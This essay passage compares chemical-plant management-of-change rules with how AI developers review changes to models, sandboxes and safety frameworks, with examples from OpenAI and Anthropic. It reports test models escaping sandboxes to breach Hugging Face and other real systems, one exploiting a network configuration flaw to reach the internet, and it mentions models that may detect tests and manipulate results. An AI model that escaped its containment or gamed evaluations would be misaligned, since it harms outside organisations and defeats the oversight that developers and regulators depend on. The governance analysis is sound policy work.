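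### When test environments reached real systems

Several changes that caused trouble in 2026 were to a model's surroundings rather than to the model itself. Developers use a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model away from real systems, to test dangerous skills such as hacking. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also breached real systems. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that the breaches affected three organisations and that the tests were misconfigured.

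In a further lapse at OpenAI on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post.

A model's developers may have accepted its hacking skills on the assumption that it could not reach the internet, and a wrong network setting would make that assumption false. An engineer may still see the change as routine, because it involves no new model and crosses no capability threshold. Conoco's use of a vent for water injection at Humber was similarly easy to overlook as a safety change.

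The firms have mostly described how they now contain models and look for weaknesses. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It restructured its research systems to train its most advanced models behind several layers of isolation, without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try repeatedly to escape, which tests the actual settings rather than the recorded ones. It has also built a central control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds.

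These measures should catch some bad configurations, but only after someone has put them in place. An MOC reviewer would want to know who could change the network settings, who had to approve the change, and whether anyone retested the isolation before the model resumed work. The review OpenAI requires between stages would resolve these questions only if the reviewers examined the settings and nobody changed them afterwards.

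In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the requirements. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These pauses must have been expensive, so they are good evidence that internal review can sometimes overrule production, although OpenAI announced them after the July break-in.

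OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment, the most important step. However, OpenAI itself invites the evaluators and decides what to do with their findings.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can reject the modification beforehand.

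Because a developer must follow its published framework, it could face a penalty for ignoring its own approval procedure. But if it found a safeguard too expensive, it could remove the requirement from the framework, stop applying the safeguard, and explain the change up to a month later. The change would be public, but the law wouldn't require anyone outside the firm to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

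The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must assess its framework at least once a year and record how and why it has changed. It must also give the EU's AI Office the full text of an update within five business days of confirming it. The office does not have to accept the update first, but the AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore intervene to stop the use of a dangerous model in Europe, as an American or British inspector can intervene at a chemical plant.

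New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and reports to the state rather than advance approval. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An auditor can discover that a firm skipped its own approval steps but has no power to stop a change.

The newest national commitment is a voluntary accord that the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reported to a board committee could question a change without depending on the managers who wanted it. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company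 could keep the change over the auditor's objection.

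## Could AI developers rely on internal change review without a regulator's approval?

An AI developer could adopt a written MOC procedure, authorise its own changes and record each one. It would still have to publish or report some changes, as several laws already require, but it would not need a regulator's approval beforehand. Its position would be much like that of an American chemical plant under paragraph (l), except that the plant can also draw on decades of engineering knowledge and is subject to inspections and accident investigations.

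The procedure would cover revisions to the safety framework, further training of a model, and changes to safeguards, tools and network settings. For example, an engineer might want to let a hacking test reach one outside website. Reviewers would ask why the test needs the connection, what a model with hacking skills could do with it, when access will end and who may approve it. A second engineer would then check the actual setting before the test resumed.

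### Who has proposed something similar

AI researchers who seek lessons on safety regulation from other industries often turn to nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Chemical MOC seems to have received less attention, but some proposals resemble it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats retraining, new data and connections to new tools as changes that may invalidate earlier evidence of safety. It suggests comparing each new version with the previous one and logging who approved each release. A developer that compared only successive versions could find each about as safe as the one before while the risk slowly grew, so reviewers should also compare each version with the one they first judged acceptable.

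In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that developers need internal auditors who tell the board whether the company's risk management works. These auditors could check change reviews without involving a regulator. Schuett warns that senior managers may capture the auditors, that audits add friction, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, such as how much technical information auditors should see and how to keep them independent without putting secrets at risk.

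Other proposals would require more than the firm's own approval. *The Nuclear Analogy* describes Wasil's recommendation that developers be required to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Anthropic approves its own changes, but it wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. It suggested that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary schemes in the meantime.

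### The case for letting developers decide

Internal approval is fast, and AI developers change their systems often. Even Anthropic's safety framework, which should change less often than its software, was revised four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. A British offshore operator must normally give three months' notice of a material change. Under the same rule, if all these revisions had been material, Anthropic would have had to submit each new revision before it had a decision on the previous one.

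Delaying a change for approval can also be dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 plans for its safeguards, kept on its page of policy updates, included rapid patches for newly discovered "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). If a regulator had to approve each patch, anyone who knew the jailbreak could keep using it during the review.

A developer's own staff know its models best. Anthropic admits that it often can't tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a regulator would face the same uncertainty with less experience of the model. A government would also need years to set up a licensing body with enough experts, whereas a developer could start using a management of change procedure next month.

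A developer could also keep much better records than a chemical plant. At Flixborough, the only drawing of the bypass was in chalk on the workshop floor. Software can log who changed a setting, when, and what it was before. In Version 3.0, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. Investigators could use such logs to reconstruct a bad decision in detail. Engineers could often restore the earlier version of a system within minutes, although they could not take back a stolen model.

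### Which supports exist for AI in late 2026

Reviewers at chemical plants work from a documented design. A plant must keep records of its safe operating limits, piping diagrams and the design basis of its relief system. If the original information no longer exists, OSHA lets the firm reconstruct it during its process hazard analysis. AI developers can document a test environment just as precisely. Anthropic's non-binding 2024 security plans called for engineers to define all new production infrastructure in code and for the security team to review infrastructure changes. This is close to MOC for network settings.

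A trained model has no comparable design document. Its developers know the data and the training method, but they cannot predict from these everything the model will be able to do. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Reviewers may therefore not know what capabilities they are approving until the training run has finished.

Chemical engineers also understand fairly well how their equipment fails. If a hazard analysis finds that a major incident is possible, a California refinery must estimate how well each safeguard would work, using failure rates from its own site or the industry. AI developers have no data as reliable for such a calculation. Anthropic also warns that advanced models may be able to detect tests and manipulate the results, a problem that engineers don't face when they inspect a pipe for corrosion.

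Refineries sometimes install equipment that no established engineering practice covers. California Department of Industrial Relations rules then require the refinery to document that it designs, inspects, tests and operates the equipment safely. An AI developer could do the same, but reviewers would have few agreed standards for comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often they call for tests, and the margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk management in frontier AI as still comparatively limited.

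The law provides for penalties in both the chemical and AI industries, and the small fines at Geismar suggest that those in the chemical industry are not much tougher. British offshore law is tougher because it allows prison sentences.

Inspection is a bigger gap. California and the EU both rely heavily on documents that developers write. GovAI mentions quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under the California law and safety reports under the EU's code of practice. Officials can learn a lot from these reports, but someone also has to check that they are true, as the mistaken records at Geismar showed.

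There also appears to be no standing public body that investigates the causes of AI accidents, as the Chemical Safety Board does for chemical accidents. An outsider who wants to study a break-in by a model generally needs the developer's permission to see the logs. Even if a developer kept excellent records, they would therefore be of limited use to anyone else.

California's SB 53 protects certain AI workers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports and protect the people who make them. It also lets staff report to an executive who does not work under the officer in charge of the policy, and it shares unredacted risk reports with most staff. But unlike California's refinery rule, Anthropic's policy gives staff no right to join a change review or stop dangerous work.

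Internal management of change (MOC) suits some AI changes much better than others. Reviewers can compare a network setting or an access rule with a written design, and a colleague can test it the same day. For a new round of training, a developer could follow the procedure perfectly and still have little idea whether the resulting model will be safe.

### Three tests of Anthropic's version 3.0

The chemical and offshore rules do not apply to AI companies, but they can show what questions a formal change review might have covered when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

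The federal rule covers changes to procedures. A safety framework is similar to a procedure, since it sets out when staff should stop. Anthropic published something on nearly all of the five matters OSHA lists, but a reviewer could have asked for more.

| OSHA's matter | What Anthropic published | What a reviewer could still have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Its tests were ambiguous, governments were slow, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards | Will public goals push the company to build safeguards as hard as the threat of a pause did? |
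| Safety and health | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | How much more risk will the company's own models create if it goes ahead? |
| Procedures | Regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and some outside review | What must a training team do if a model outgrows its safeguards? |
| Time period | The policy stays in force until the next revision | Would a temporary exception be enough? |
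| Authorisation | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Should someone with no financial interest have to agree? |

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, says that one aim of the pledge was to create "forcing functions", so that a company would have to finish its safeguards before it could train a more capable model. Anthropic expects the public goals in its roadmap to have a similar effect. By April it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research and completing an internal report on data retention. This is mildly encouraging, but neither goal would have required the company to hold back a model.

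Anthropic could also have made a temporary exception. A footnote in version 2.2 let it lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. GovAI thinks the open rewrite was better, because relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. A reviewer might have accepted GovAI's reasoning, but Anthropic would at least have had to explain why it needed a permanent change when the emergency had not yet happened.

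Version 3.0 could probably have passed OSHA's test as it stood, since paragraph (l) sets no standard for the answers.

The British offshore test for a material change cannot apply literally, because no regulator had accepted version 2.2. The nearest substitute for a regulator's reasons for accepting it is the basis on which Anthropic had asked the public to trust it, and the pledge was central to that. GovAI points out that the footnote had always made the pledge conditional and that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. But a British operator must submit a change that warrants reviewing the risk controls, even if the controls stay the same. By this test, version 3.0 was clearly a material change.

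*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* would have required a company in Anthropic's position to submit a marked-up text by late November 2025, and would have kept the old pledge in force until the regulator accepted the new one. The regulator would also have needed a standard for deciding whether to accept it. An offshore inspector can compare how long a fire would burn with how long a refuge would last, but nobody has an equally clear way to judge whether a pause by one developer makes the world safer.

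California's 2017 definition of a major change is harder to apply to a revised policy. The definition includes any change that makes an existing hazard worse. Removing a policy could do that, because California expressly lists policies as procedural safeguards. A revised policy would not qualify as a new process, new equipment or a new material, although a new model might, and the revision itself did not take any model outside a limit.

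Even an unreliable safeguard can be worth reviewing before a firm removes it. It is unclear how much protection Anthropic's pledge to pause provided, and GovAI already doubted that the company would keep it. But suppose the pledge would have held in three out of ten cases where safeguards were not ready, and that without it the company would never pause. Anthropic would then go ahead in ten cases instead of seven, an increase of 43%.

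Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors would not help it much under California's definition, which covers only the hazards of the refinery's own process.

If the change were major, California would require two analyses. The first, a damage mechanism review, would be hard to carry out because nobody has a list of the ways a model can go wrong comparable to the known forms of corrosion and cracking. The second, a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, would be more useful. The team would have to ask whether the company could avoid the hazard, for example by not training the model, before it considered filters or monitoring. Under the narrower definition that the California Department of Industrial Relations (2025) proposed, the change would be major only if it led to operation outside the safe limits. Anthropic could then probably have avoided both analyses, because version 3.0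 also rewrote the limits.

### Would a developer call its own changes minor?

A developer that classifies its own changes has a reason to call them minor, especially if a competitor is about to release a better model. Even honest managers can do this by giving themselves the benefit of the doubt, because the effects of changes to AI systems are often uncertain.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it might then have to pay for expensive safeguards or pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced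 that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. A refinery that raised a temperature limit just as it became hard to tell whether the limit had been reached would have to answer difficult questions about the change.

Anthropic also called its 2025 amendment on insiders a "minor revision", although the amendment weakened the security standard. Under an MOC procedure that gives minor changes a lighter review, that label would have reduced the scrutiny the amendment received.

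Companies don't always give in to competitive pressure, though. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold for biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it believed its policy did not require one. It also openly described version 3.0 of the policy as a comprehensive rewrite. A company that cares about its reputation may classify an important change correctly when it expects outsiders to read the text.

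Some mistakes will also be innocent. In *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, the law firm Fisher Phillips bets that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel specialists have read OSHA's memorandum on organisational change. This is a guess, but it suggests that people can overlook a type of change for years even in an industry with a legal duty to review it. An AI engineer who has never heard of MOC may be even less likely to see a network setting as a safety decision.

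Defenders of internal approval can point out that Britain also lets the firm classify changes first, so self-classification does not make a system worthless.

But a British operator risks much more by misclassifying a revision than an AI developer would under the internal-only model. HSE can challenge the operator's classification, and a misclassified revision has no legal effect. The AI developer's revision would take effect even if it were misclassified, and an outsider who disagreed could only complain. The British comparison therefore supports letting developers make the initial classification, subject to a regulator's challenge.

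### Designs between internal approval and licensing

A government could let AI developers keep approving most changes internally, while adding some outside pressure. The delays in the table are based partly on existing rules and partly on reasonable guesses.

| Design | What it needs | Delay before a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval with notice to a regulator | Officials who read the notices and can object | None, or about two weeks if the regulator gets time to object | A busy regulator may not respond |
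| Outside audit | Independent experts with access to systems and logs | None for a yearly audit, about 30 days if auditors comment first | A yearly audit may come months after a bad change |
| Worker participation | A legal right to join reviews and protection for dissent | Hours to a few days | Managers can overrule the workers, who may also want a fast release |
| Regulator's acceptance of a short list of changes | A legal standard, expert staff and an emergency route | Up to three months on the British model | The firm may fail to recognise a listed change |

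Notice would be the easiest to add, because developers already send governments some of the information it would contain. The important change would be to require notice before a revision takes effect. It should also be a legal duty, because a firm can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it revises its policy. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include this promise, though Anthropic may still give such notice under its separate legal compliance documents.

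Outside audits, discussed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and other work, need qualified auditors, and Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of review it wants. GovAI replies that developers could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, since new auditing firms need customers. Auditors who depended on a few AI companies for all their income might hesitate to criticise them, so a government or an industry fund might need to pay for the audits. An audit would have the most effect if the developer had to wait for the result before weakening a safeguard.

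Worker participation would probably give the most protection for the least delay. The person who maintains a test environment may know about a connection that managers don't. A developer could put such a person on every review and require managers to answer objections in writing, as California does for refineries. This would help less with a revision like version 3.0, where the main disagreement was about competitors and governments.

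The list of changes that need a regulator's acceptance would have to be short and easy to apply. It might include weakening a published safeguard, raising a capability threshold, or giving internet access to a model with dangerous hacking skills. A developer could tighten a safeguard at once and notify the regulator afterwards, so urgent patches would not have to wait. The developer would still need to review the patch, since an apparent improvement can cause trouble elsewhere, as the stiffer gasket did.

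The regulator would not need to be enormous. GovAI counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in early 2026. If each submitted six listed changes a year, and each change took three specialists 20 working days, the work would come to:

12 × 6 × 3 × 20 = 4,320 working days a year

At 220 working days a year each, that is about 20 specialists. The workload is invented, but a government could afford a team of that size. Recruiting them might be harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

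Waiting for a regulator would hurt developers much more for some changes than for others. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful competitors pressed on, had not yet arisen. A three-month wait for that revision would therefore probably have done it little harm. A three-month wait before every new model would do far more, because competitors in countries without the rule would not have to wait. A legislature could limit the delays by requiring the regulator's acceptance only for changes to the safety rules and letting developers approve most releases internally, with notice.

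All four designs depend on someone recognising that a change is under way. AI developers have an advantage over chemical plants here, because they can set up their systems to reject any new network setting that has no approval attached, whereas a fitter can install the wrong gasket without telling anyone. Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory review of production code and approval by more than one person for access to its models. If developers also made test environments reject unapproved changes, an engineer could not bypass the review by treating a change as routine, though the reviewers could still approve a bad setting.
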